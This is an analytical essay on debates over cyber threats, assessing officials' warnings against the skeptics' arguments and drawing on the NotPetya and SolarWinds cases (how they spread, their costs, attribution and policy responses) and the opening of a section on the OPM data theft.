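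In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay replied that Kello had ignored the skeptics' published research and had quoted officials without asking whether they might be exaggerating. He also asked where all the major cyberattacks were, if attacking was so easy. Kello responded, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" He suggested that states might have held back because cyberweapons were so dangerous that they feared retaliation or damage to themselves.

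That could be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, since years without a major attack would be consistent with either harmless or terrifying weapons. It also conflicts with Clarke's view that deterrence would fail in cyberspace because nobody had demonstrated what the weapons could do.

Kello's better argument was that a government could mistake spying for preparation to attack, or that people outside any government could start a crisis that governments struggled to stop. This argument did not depend on catastrophe, which he thought might be the least probable danger, and he was willing to grant that hacking had killed nobody and was a poor tool of coercion. His example was the 2007 attack that knocked out websites and networks in Estonia. He wrote that Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's promise of collective defence. No war followed, so the case shows a risk of escalation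 that did not materialise.

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett developed the idea of harm without war into a theory in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). According to Watcharaporn's *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (2026), they claim that cyberspace rewards exploitation more than coercion, which keeps most competition below the level of armed conflict. A state that finds a hole in a rival's network gains more by using it quietly than by making a threat that prompts the rival to close it. No single theft is worth going to war over, so the state usually keeps what it took and tries again, and the small gains add up.

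Persistence theory and Lindsay's theory both predict plenty of hacking and little war, so a long list of intrusions cannot decide between them. Lindsay thought "death by a thousand cuts" unlikely, while persistence theorists think states gain an advantage by accumulating small intrusions. To support their view, persistence theorists would need evidence that stolen information had given a state a lasting advantage, but it is hard to observe whether a state has absorbed what it stole.

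### Martin on hype and China

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that most warnings are wrong and that one is right. His *Typhoons in Cyberspace* (2025) describes a remarkably stable threat. Experts would have named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as the main hostile states in 2015, and would give the same list ten years later. Russia-based criminals, not governments, caused the serious disruption to energy and health services in the 2020s. Russia's hackers underperformed in Ukraine. Martin says the commercial hype that the threat is always getting worse is "objectively untrue" and makes real changes harder to notice.

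Martin considers China's change in approach by far the most significant shift in the cyber threat in well over a decade. Until about 2013, Chinese hackers were clumsy, loosely organised and mostly after companies' secrets. Xi Jinping then centralised them, and a 2015 agreement with Obama reduced commercial spying for several years, with exceptions. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance also shocked Beijing into treating technology as a contest for power. Since about 2020, Martin argues, China has pursued political goals more strategically and has prepared to disrupt Western infrastructure as well as spy on it.

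Martin also writes that China had previously shown no signs of preparing such disruption. That is hard to reconcile with Lewis and Clarke in 2010 and Rogers in 2014, who all described foreign intruders scouting or entering the American grid. They may have seen early signs that Martin discounts, or mistaken ordinary spying for preparation. If they were mistaken, later Chinese operations would make their warnings look better supported than they were.

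### Warners' statements that events could test

None of these statements includes a numerical probability, and only McConnell's has a time limit. Several are claims about conditions at the time, which later discoveries could confirm or disprove.

1. February 2010, McConnell: the United States will suffer a catastrophic cyber event because it will not reduce the risk; a reporter's paraphrase adds "within the next few years".
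2. February 2010, Lewis: espionage does the United States more harm than any other cyber activity, and China and Russia are unlikely to launch cyber strikes on it short of armed conflict.
3. April 2010, Clarke: the odds that North Korea will launch a cyberattack are pretty high.
4. 2010, Clarke: China has likely penetrated every major American corporation, every research laboratory and most government agencies.
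5. April 2010, Clarke: governments are constantly trying to hide trapdoors in hardware and software before and after sale.
6. October 2012, Panetta: intruders have already gained access to some of the control systems that run American infrastructure.
7. October 2012, Panetta: a cyberattack could be as destructive as the attacks of 11 September 2001.
8. November 2014, Rogers: China and one or two other countries can shut down the grid in parts of the United States, and a dramatic attack is a matter of when, not if.
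9. 2015, Brenner: public information understates how often hackers attack companies and how severe the attacks are.
10. 2015, Brenner: China can readily use some kinds of stolen information, including exploration data and negotiating plans.
11. 2015, Brenner: China or Russia could exploit weaknesses in civilian networks during a crisis.
12. 2022, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett: states gain more in cyberspace by exploiting weaknesses than by coercion, and these gains can add up without war.
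13. 2025, Martin: China has moved from opportunistic theft to strategic spying and preparation for disruption, while the threat from other states has stayed largely stable.

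## Does the harm from a cyberattack stay contained? NotPetya

Gartzke asked what one government could gain by hacking another, and said little about harm to anyone else. NotPetya, the program that wiped computers in Ukraine in June 2017, is the best-known case of spillover, or damage to organisations and countries the attacker was not targeting. It disrupted a Danish shipping company, an American drug maker and a group of Pennsylvania hospitals, and also reached Russia, whose military had released it.

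### From a Ukrainian tax program to 65 countries

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), reconstructed the preparations from forensic reports and interviews in Ukraine. The hackers, from a Russian military intelligence unit that security companies call Sandworm, took about six months to adapt existing ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands money for the key. By May 2017 they had broken into Intellect Services, the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses used to report their taxes. The company had last updated its server in February 2013. In what may have been a trial run, the hackers sent a different program through the server and infected 134 victims.

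On 22 June they hid NotPetya in an M.E.Doc update, which customers' computers installed automatically. This was a supply-chain compromise, like the later SolarWinds operation. Five days later they activated the program on every infected machine, and it began copying itself across networks without anyone clicking on anything.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, describes two tools that let NotPetya spread. The NSA had developed EternalBlue, a way of breaking into Windows computers, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many firms delay updates because they fear the updates will interfere with other software. The second tool, Mimikatz, extracted administrators' passwords from an infected computer's memory. Those passwords also opened computers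 that had the fix, so one unpatched computer could endanger a whole company.

NotPetya then scrambled the disks and displayed a ransom demand as a disguise. The program kept no record of the keys, so victims who paid could not get their files back.

M.E.Doc was a good entry point for hurting Ukraine because almost any company doing business there might have it, including the local offices of multinationals. But the hackers' choice of entry point determined only which computers NotPetya reached first. After that, it spread according to which machines were connected and which passwords worked on them. Large companies often run their offices as one network, so an administrator's password from a Ukrainian branch could give access to computers at headquarters. The British advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because it had never fully connected its systems.

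Microsoft avoided worse damage by cutting Ukraine off from its network. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* quotes Microsoft's security chief, Bret Arsenault, as saying the company had "seconds to make the decision" after learning that a supplier's device was infected.

### What it cost

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and about 4,500 news articles for firms that NotPetya hit directly. They identified eight listed companies with reported losses totaling $1.8 billion, most of it at four of them.

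| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million in 2017 | Production, research and sales stopped for a time, and it could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx (parcels) | $400 million | Its subsidiary TNT was still doing some work by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | It reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and its volume fell by 20% |
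| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Its logistics broke down worldwide, and repairing its networks cost $84 million |

Some of these figures later rose. Verisk, a company that tracks losses for insurers, put the cost to FedEx at about $1 billion. *Does Your Cyber Insurance Cover a State-Sponsored Attack?* (Bateman, 2020) gives Merck's loss as $1.3 billion. The list also leaves out Ukrainian and Russian firms, private companies, government agencies and hospitals.

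Most accounts put the worldwide cost of NotPetya at $10 billion. Tom Johansmeyer, who researches cyber insurance at the University of Kent, calls this the official US estimate, but he found almost no published method behind the public estimates of such losses. In a March 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he added up losses he could trace to particular victims and reached $4.9 billion. He assumed that companies that published no figure had lost little, because a large listed company would have had to disclose a serious loss. That is reasonable for listed companies, but it doesn't apply to small Ukrainian businesses.

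Ukraine's own loss is just as uncertain. Maschmeyer puts it at about 0.5% of the country's GDP. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces that figure to Ukraine's finance minister, who offered it as his "boldest assumption". That share of GDP comes to at most $560 million, and Johansmeyer thinks the actual loss could be as low as $200 million.

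Crosignani and colleagues also measured losses that no company's own report would show. They used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared each one's profits from 2014 to 2018 with those of firms of similar size in the same industry and country that had no such link. For example, if two similar American manufacturers used different shipping lines and only one used Maersk, the difference in how their profits changed after June 2017 would estimate what the disruption at Maersk cost its customer.

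Customers' operating profits fell by 1.3 percentage points of total assets relative to the comparison firms, or about a quarter of the typical firm's profit. The paper's conservative estimate of the customers' loss is $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies had reported. It found no significant effect on the customers' own customers or on suppliers, who could still deliver or sell to someone else. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry lost nothing.

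The $7.3 billion estimate has a wide margin of error. The standard error on the 1.3 points is 0.6, so the true drop could plausibly be from 0.1 to 2.5 points. Competitors may also have gained some of what these customers lost, in which case the loss to the world economy was smaller. The $7.3 billion and the $1.8 billion add up to close to the official estimate of $10 billion, but that may be a coincidence, since the official estimate has no published breakdown.

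### Who did it, and was it war?

Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018. RFE/RL's *U.S. Blames Russia For 'Destructive' 2017 Cyberattack, Vows 'Consequences'* (2018) quotes the White House calling it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names six officers of Unit 74455 and accuses four of them of writing parts of NotPetya.

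The indictment also describes the worst documented effect on people. Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania with two hospitals, could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week, or its administrative systems for almost a month. Prosecutors called this a threat to public health and safety, but the department's announcement mentions no deaths.

Blaming Russia's military for NotPetya complicated the victims' insurance claims. Merck's insurers refused to pay its property claims, citing a standard exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. Zurich, which insured Mondelez, refused for the same reason, although according to Leader's Edge the policy expressly covered damage from "the malicious introduction of machine code". Merck sued in New Jersey and won. In May 2023 an appeals court upheld the ruling, holding that the exclusion required military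 action and did not apply to an attack that spread through a civilian company's accounting software. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

The judges were interpreting a contract and had no need of a theory of war, but they ended up close to Rid's.

### Which skeptical claims it contradicts

NotPetya contradicts Gartzke's expectation that people would repair the damage from a major cyberattack quickly and at fairly modest cost. Maersk rebuilt its systems in ten days, which supports him on speed, but TNT's recovery took far longer. A skeptic could reply that the costs were modest for companies of this size, since Maersk's loss was about 1% of its annual revenue. They were also modest for national economies, with the possible exception of Ukraine's. The losses were large mainly for particular businesses and for customers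 who had no alternative.

The idea that hacking between rivals stays regional held up less well. Valeriano and Maness based it on disputes up to 2011. Their method paired each attacker with the government it targeted, so it would record NotPetya as another regional incident between Russia and Ukraine, even though most of the cost fell elsewhere.

Their severity scale has a similar gap. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* uses a later version of this data, with a scale from 0 to 10 on which 10 means mass deaths. No Russian operation against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020 rated above 5. The upper half of the scale is reserved for physical destruction and death, so an attack that causes neither will rate as moderate even if it costs bystanders billions of dollars.

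But Gartzke mainly argued that hacking would win little for the attacker, and NotPetya supports this. Russia wanted to stop Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union, yet Ukraine's association agreement with the EU took full effect on 1 September 2017, about two months after the attack. Maschmeyer grants that the damage to Ukraine's economy shifted the balance of power somewhat in Russia's favour, but he bases this on the minister's figure of 0.5%. He found no sign that Russia had timed the attack to support its troops or diplomats.

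### Was losing control a weakness of the weapon?

Martin Libicki (2020), who teaches cybersecurity at the US Naval Academy, argued that Moscow probably didn't regard NotPetya as a resounding victory, because neither Russia nor an imitator had followed it with another attack of that size. But a government might also choose not to repeat a successful attack, for example because the victims had since fixed the weaknesses it exploited.

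Maschmeyer offers a theory of why the attack went wrong. He compares hacking to older kinds of subversion, in which spies secretly use an opponent's own institutions against it. He argues that because hackers have to work in secret through systems that someone else built, improving an operation's speed, intensity or control usually makes the other two worse. He calls this the subversive trilemma. Intensity covers both how badly an operation damages each victim and how many victims it reaches, and control covers both the systems and the effects.

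Sandworm's other operations in Ukraine show the trade-off. The group took 31 months to prepare its December 2016 attack on Kyiv's power supply, which could in theory have damaged equipment. The hackers entered some network addresses incorrectly, and engineers restored power in 75 minutes. For NotPetya they worked much faster and let the program spread by itself. The antivirus researcher Anton Cherepanov, whom Maschmeyer quotes, concluded that the hackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities". Four months later the same group released BadRabbit, which used largely the same code, but its encryption was reversible and it spread only when people clicked on a fake software update. BadRabbit took twelve months to develop and hit about 200 targets.

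BadRabbit was smaller than NotPetya, but it is weaker evidence of better control than it seems, because it was a Russian operation and 65% of its victims were in Russia. Maschmeyer is also comparing only a handful of operations by one group, and he has to infer what the hackers intended from how their code behaved. They might have foreseen that foreign companies with Ukrainian offices would suffer and not cared.

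According to the theory, the spillover was bad for Russia, so it matters how much Russia suffered for it. Maschmeyer counts American sanctions and the 2020 indictment as significant unforeseen harms to Russia. Libicki saw few known reprisals beyond some tightening of sanctions, and Johansmeyer thinks Russia's own economic losses, perhaps $245 million, were too small to change its plans. He estimated this by scaling down Western companies' losses by a factor he admits is arbitrary, but even triple that amount would be small for a country of Russia's size. Prosecutors also allege in the indictment that two of NotPetya's developers later helped build the program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, so the unit apparently kept them on.

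If Russia suffered little for NotPetya, it had little reason to avoid another accident. The trilemma may well explain why NotPetya was a poor weapon, but it also implies that attackers who try to do a lot of damage quickly will tend to lose control of it, which puts bystanders at risk.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, saw NotPetya as part of a trend that worried them more than any single attack. They observed that states' cyber operations had grown more aggressive each decade, even though no state had answered a cyberattack with armed force. They thought this restraint might depend on relatively peaceful times and could fail in a severe crisis.

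### The spillover that people expected in 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was such a crisis, and it came a few months after Maschmeyer published his theory. *Ukraine, Cyberattacks, and the Lessons for International Law* (Eichensehr 2022) recounts that experts had warned that Russian cyberattacks would accompany the invasion and might spread to other countries. Some expected much more. CSIS quotes Keir Giles of the London think tank Chatham House, who found it hard to see what tanks would achieve when missile strikes or "a destructive cyber onslaught" could force concessions from Kyiv. Healey thought that another operation like SolarWinds might coerce the United States into backing down.

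No worldwide outbreak like NotPetya followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CSIS counted 47 publicly attributed Russian operations between late November 2021 and early May 2022. The rate of recorded intrusions was 75% higher than before the war, but their average severity was lower. These counts include only what investigators had found and published by then.

Better defences cannot fully explain why the damage stayed in Ukraine. In *Defending Ukraine*, published in June 2022, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported that the Russian military had launched several waves of destructive attacks on 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies. Smith (2022) wrote that Russia had been careful to confine its wiping programs to particular networks inside the country, unlike NotPetya, which could jump from one network to another. He also credited modern defences, some of which Microsoft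 sells, with blocking many of the attacks. But a program designed to stay in one network won't reach Poland even if defences fail to block it.

Russia also tried to break into networks outside Ukraine for espionage. Microsoft detected attempts against 128 organisations in 42 countries, and 29% of the attempts succeeded.

This is roughly what the trilemma predicts, since Russia kept control but caused less destruction as a result. That summer, Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's low opinion of cyber operations ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, answered that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent, and few goals are more urgent than winning a war.

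But Eichensehr lists other possible explanations for Russia's restraint. Russia may have expected a quick victory and not bothered to prepare, feared that spillover would bring NATO into the war, or found artillery simpler. If fear of NATO was the reason, an attacker in a different political situation might not show the same restraint.

Russia's attack on Viasat is the exception. As the invasion began, Russia attacked the company's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's military and police used. A Ukrainian official later described "a huge loss in communications in the very beginning of the war". Customers in Poland, France and other countries also lost their connections, and thousands of German wind turbines were still offline a month later.

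The Viasat attack had a clear military purpose, and nothing suggests that its damage multiplied as NotPetya's had. The damage still crossed borders, because Ukrainian soldiers and German wind farms were customers of the same company. To contain an attack, the attacker therefore has to know who else depends on the target as well as confine the malware. The attack supports Gartzke's prediction that an invader would also hack its enemy's defences, but, like NotPetya, it harmed bystanders.

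### Was NotPetya an outlier?

Johansmeyer is the only source here who attempts a long record. He counts 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, meaning events that hit many organisations and cost at least $800 million in today's money. Only three were state operations: Yaha, a worm of 2002 and 2003 that he attributes to India, North Korea's WannaCry in May 2017, and NotPetya. By his figures, Yaha cost about as much as the other two together. In an earlier version of his data, NotPetya cost less than the average catastrophe, because criminal and amateur worms in 2003 and 2004 had apparently cost far more. He admits that many of his estimates come from news sites and company blogs, with hardly any explanation of how they were made.

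Three state operations in about 28 years is about one every nine years. If they happened at random at that rate, a gap as long as the one from NotPetya to March 2026, when Johansmeyer published his count, would occur about 40% of the time. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks have become rarer.

The stronger argument for calling NotPetya an outlier is that WannaCry, weeks earlier, spread with the same leaked NSA tool, so two of the three cases may share one unusual cause. If so, the risk of another NotPetya depends largely on how often someone obtains a similarly powerful way into very common software before most users have installed the fix.

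Better loss data would help, especially audited figures from companies that never published any. It would also help to count the self-spreading programs that states released but that died out, because a large number would suggest that NotPetya was an ordinary operation with unusual luck. Russian records could show whether Sandworm's commanders wanted to hit foreign companies and whether they punished anyone afterwards. If the commanders did want to hit those companies, Maschmeyer's account of a blunder would be wrong, and the careful attacks of 2022 would reflect a change of policy that Moscow could reverse.

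## How selective was the spying through SolarWinds?

NotPetya spread through a tampered update to ordinary business software and wrecked whatever computers it could reach. Less than three years later, Russian spies used the same method with SolarWinds software and gained possible access to thousands of organisations, but investigators found that they had gone further into only about a hundred. If the spies were respecting some limit, that supports the skeptics' view that states show restraint. But they may have stopped because each extra victim meant more work and a greater risk of discovery, in which case a later operation could be much larger.

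### From a test run to a back door

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Intruders had entered the company's systems by about January 2019, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021). SolarWinds never established how they got in, but thought they had most likely used an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed a password or tricked an employee. The security researcher Tarah Wheeler noted in Brookings' *The danger in calling the SolarWinds breach an ‘act of war’* that one SolarWinds server had the password "solarwinds123". That is evidence of careless security, but it doesn't show how these intruders got in.

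The intruders spent at least nine months studying SolarWinds and reading some of its email. They planted a tool in its build system, the automated software that turns programmers' stored code into the program customers install. The tool added the intruders' code to Orion during assembly and left the stored code unchanged. SolarWinds then digitally signed the finished update to assure customers that it was authentic, so the intruders' code went out under a genuine signature.

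They tested the method with harmless code in October 2019. Updates containing a working back door went to customers between March and June 2020.

After a customer installed the update, the back door did nothing for at least eleven days, which made staff less likely to connect any odd traffic with it. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that it then looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down. Next it tried to contact the operators, which it could do only from a server connected to the internet. Orion does not need an internet connection, as SolarWinds' chief executive noted in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021). The US tax agency had kept its Orion server offline, so its copy of the back door could not contact the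 operators.

The operators chose victims from the organisations whose servers did report. Microsoft estimated in *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) that they spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools, and probably began working by hand inside the selected networks in May 2020. They installed versions of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to imitate attackers. They stole the credentials that a network uses to recognise staff, logged in as employees, and read particular people's emails and documents. In June they removed their code from SolarWinds' build system.

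### How FireEye found it

Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, traced the discovery to an alert in late November 2020. A FireEye employee's account had a second phone registered to receive login codes, which the employee had not added. About 100 people worked on the investigation. On 8 December FireEye announced that a state had probably broken in and targeted the tools it used to test customers' defences.

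FireEye still did not know how the intruders had entered. The earliest trace of them was on a SolarWinds server, so the investigators took the Orion software apart. They found the back door among 3,500 executable files and more than a million lines of low-level code. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and the public the next day. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy then used a feature of the malicious code to stop it running. This did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network.

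By then the back door had been in customers' networks for almost nine months, and no government agency had noticed it. The operators worked from servers inside the United States, where the National Security Agency may not monitor domestic networks. They also kept their visits short. Mandia, quoted in Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, said they would be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week. Senator Marco Rubio thought the operation might still have been running in February 2021 if FireEye had not investigated its own alert.

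### From 18,000 downloads to about a hundred victims

The figure of 18,000 comes from SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors dated 14 December. The company had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a tampered version. On 5 January, CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), also signed by the FBI, ODNI and NSA, reported that the intruders had followed up in fewer than ten federal agencies. On 17 February, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave fuller numbers in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021).

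| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Orion customers who received a warning | About 33,000 | SolarWinds |
| Customers who may have had a tampered version | Fewer than 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| Customers hacked through the back door | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds |
| Federal agencies compromised | 9 | White House |
| Companies compromised | About 100 | White House |

The last two rows add up to 0.6% of 18,000, but that percentage compares different groups. SolarWinds based the 18,000 on its download records. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, so the operators had fewer than 18,000 networks to choose from. The intruders also reached some victims without using Orion. Senators cited a Wall Street Journal report that about 30% of the victims had no link to SolarWinds. Mandia said the group's most common method besides Orion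 was trying passwords, many of them probably stolen from unrelated websites.

The victim count also includes only the victims that investigators found. Microsoft identified 60 among its own customers, but it could see the intruders only when they used its cloud services. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of internet traffic records, and it had an interest in a low figure. The Council on Foreign Relations adds the US court system and several state and local agencies to the victims.

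These errors would have to be very large to change the general picture. Even if only 6,000 servers could report back, and there were about 220 victims of which investigators found only half, the operators would still have followed up fewer than 4% of the networks open to them.

Microsoft's Brad Smith told the senators that 82% of the 60 victims the spies chose were private organisations, and that there were also victims in seven other countries. He thought the spies wanted some of them as a route into better-defended government networks, and wanted technology companies partly to learn what those companies knew about Russian hackers. FireEye and Microsoft were among the victims. The intruders looked at Microsoft's source code, although Smith said the company's security did not depend on keeping that code secret.

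### Why did they follow up so few?

Mandia wrote that the intruders worked with "constraint and focus", as if they had a list of what their government wanted to know. They went after particular people, searched for keywords, copied the matching documents and left. Rubio considered the spying a rather successful intelligence operation and warned against calling it an attack before the facts supported the word.

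This selectivity is good evidence of the operation's purpose but weak evidence of restraint. Most Orion customers probably had nothing Moscow wanted to read, so the spies gave up nothing by ignoring them.

The operators' care with each victim would also have limited the number of victims. Microsoft found that they prepared a different version of their tool for every machine, with its own file names, settings and server addresses, so that a defender who found one could not use it to find the rest. Microsoft called this "an incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries". The operators also switched off event logging before intensive work and switched it back on afterwards. They kept this tool separate from the Orion back door, apparently because they could accept losing the tool but not the back door.

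Each extra victim also raised the risk of discovery. If, for illustration, each had a 1% chance of noticing the intruders and tracing them to Orion, the operators would have a 63% chance of being exposed with 100 victims and would be almost certain to be exposed with 1,000. In fact, one alert at one company was enough to end the operation. A service that cared only about keeping its access would therefore have had good reason to limit the number of victims.

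It is less clear that the operators were short of people. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had estimated the whole effort required 1,000 or more engineers, a guess based on the work it could see. Even a team that large could hardly have built separate tools for each of thousands of networks and then read what it found there.

The operators' decision not to damage anything needs a separate explanation, because wiping a network takes much less labour than reading its mail. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told the committee that damaging systems was a good way to get caught. Wheeler agreed, saying that when she breaks into a computer to test its security, she listens for as long as possible and never turns it off. She also suggested that Moscow had learned from history that spying alone would bring little punishment. That would be a kind of restraint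 that depends on how Moscow expects the other side to respond.

More evidence could help to separate restraint from caution:

- The full list of networks that reported back, set beside the list of those the operators chose. Neglect of valuable targets that were easy to enter would suggest that somebody had put them off limits.
- Whether the operators disabled the back doors they did not want. Removing the code from SolarWinds' own system in June does not settle this, since Microsoft thought they might simply have had enough targets by then.
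- What the same service does when the work per victim becomes cheaper, for example through automation. A self-imposed limit would hold, while a limit set by labour would rise.
- Russian orders or internal reviews, which outsiders are unlikely to see.

Based on what investigators have published, caution and the effort each intrusion required are enough to explain why the spies pursued so few targets, without assuming they followed a rule against going further. They limited what they took, but showed no similar care about whom they exposed. Smith compared them to a burglar who wants to rob one apartment and turns off the alarms in every building in the city. Thousands of organisations had to find out whether somebody had used the back door against them, and security companies had to worry that customers would stop trusting updates, which are how most software flaws get fixed.

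### Was it more than ordinary spying?

Within days, some American politicians were describing the intrusion in terms of war. Senator Richard Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war". On 18 December 2020, five days after the disclosure, Lawson and Valeriano (2020) answered in *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t* that it was major espionage, nothing like the death and destruction Panetta had warned of. Sean Lawson studies how Americans talk about cyber threats, and Brandon Valeriano had helped compile the early incident counts. They argued that a real cyber Pearl Harbor would be impossible to miss, whereas most people had barely noticed some of the events that commentators had called by that name. They also thought doomsday talk made real threats harder to understand.

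They were right about the phrase, however many victims were later found, because the dispute was over destruction. They were less careful about scale. The same essay describes "a comprehensive violation of almost every government agency", but two months later the White House counted only nine. They did admit that nobody yet knew the scope, mainly, they said, because the field had no accepted way to measure impact. Without one, though, it was also too early to call the operation typical.

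Neuberger, by contrast, told reporters that a compromise on this scale was "more than a single incident of espionage" because the access could become disruptive. The political scientist Erica Lonergan, then writing as Erica Borghard, disagreed. In *Was SolarWinds a Different Type of Cyber Espionage?* (2021), she considered whether the operation was routine spying, spying so unusual that it fell outside normal state behaviour, or an attack. She ruled out an attack because the intruders had disrupted nothing, and she leaned towards routine spying because the Russians seemed to want specific data. She made this judgment conditional on later evidence, and later estimates that fewer than 100 customers were hacked support it.

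She thought the spying was harmful even though it was routine. Stolen email could show Russia which decisions Washington was about to make and who was making them, and could help it catch spies. Calling the operation a potential attack drew attention away from that loss. It also confused the choice of remedy, because better defences and counterintelligence deal with spying, while threats of retaliation are meant for attacks. She saw no reason to expect a sudden Russian cyberattack.

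Lonergan judged the operation mainly by what the spies were after, while Smith judged it mainly by what they had done to everyone who installed the update. She allowed for his concern by suggesting that governments might agree to limit large-scale tampering with suppliers. But the United States would have to accept the same limit, and in 2015 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said of the OPM theft that Americans would not have hesitated for a minute to do the same.

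There was also a legal objection to calling the hack an "act of war". Skingsley (2021), in *The SolarWinds hack*, explained that international law does not prohibit espionage as such. If the Russians had only spied, the United States would have no legal ground to use force or to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take in response. She also raised the possibility, which few others considered, that the Russians wanted to destroy Americans' confidence in their own systems. Exposure would do that more effectively than secrecy, but the Russians took trouble to stay hidden, so this is unlikely to have been their main aim.

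Wheeler feared that a Congress embarrassed by the breach would respond with more surveillance at home, as it had after earlier Soviet spying. She stressed that the operation had done no physical damage, which supports her case against the word "war" but leaves out what victims spent on investigating and rebuilding.

### What the skeptics had said about trusted suppliers

SolarWinds refutes none of the skeptics' main forecasts from 2011 to 2015, because none was about tampered updates. Rid and Gartzke expected spying to flourish, and Lindsay's doubts about skill and subtlety concerned China's military. But SolarWinds does count against Gartzke's suggestion that computer records might make spying easier to detect. The spies managed the records and went undetected for months in the networks of cybersecurity companies.

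Clarke, on the other side, had said in 2010 that governments were trying to hide trapdoors in software before and after its sale. The SolarWinds campaign closely matches that description. NotPetya had spread through a software update in 2017, so by 2020 the idea was familiar even to people who had ignored him. Kurtz (2021), in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats*, called the campaign a combination of methods that his company had seen for years. One of the campaign's cleverest techniques, forging the credentials that let a user into cloud services, had been public since 2017.

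The case is strong evidence of Russia's access, but what Russia gained from it is still unknown. Neuberger said the intruders had probably compromised any file or email on a network they had entered, and that officials were still assessing the damage to national security. No public account since has connected a particular Russian decision to information obtained through Orion.

### The American response

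On 14 December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected Orion products. The nine agencies that the intruders had entered then had to carry out a set clean-up and have an independent review confirm that the intruders were gone. Most had finished by 12 March 2021, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021).

Inside Defense's *U.S. intel agencies say SolarWinds hack 'likely Russian in origin'* reported that the January statement, which the agencies issued on President Trump's behalf, called the intruders "likely Russian in origin", while Trump himself suggested that China might be responsible. The American and British governments did not formally blame Russia for the operation until 15 April 2021. That day, the Biden administration announced the expulsion of ten Russian diplomatic staff, sanctions on six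 Russian technology companies, and limits on American banks' purchases of new Russian government debt.

Ashdown (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, observed that the press presented these measures as punishment for SolarWinds, while the White House tied them to Russia's conduct more generally. That makes it hard to say what penalty Russia faced for this operation. The United States also did not need to prove that Russia had broken international law to expel diplomats and restrict trade in bonds, so its response was compatible with treating the intrusion as espionage.

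In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security before the breach and about the breach itself, including in the December 2020 notice that gave the figure of 18,000. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the claims, including those about the notice, but let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, before it went to trial.

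## Was the stolen personal data ever used? OPM and Equifax

It is still unclear what Russia gained from the email it read through SolarWinds. Any benefit from the OPM and Equifax thefts would probably be easier to detect. A spy service can use a personnel file without engineers, and if it uses one to expose an undercover officer, the officer's own agency may notice. Former American officials say that Chinese intelligence used stolen data this way, but most of them spoke anonymously, and some of the dates they gave don't fit the OPM theft well.

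### What a clearance file gives away

According to ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, the OPM thieves took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people along with personnel files and background checks. The fingerprint figure in July 2015 was 1.1 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*. About 1.8 million of the 21.5 million people in the background files were not applicants themselves, and most of them were applicants' spouses or partners.

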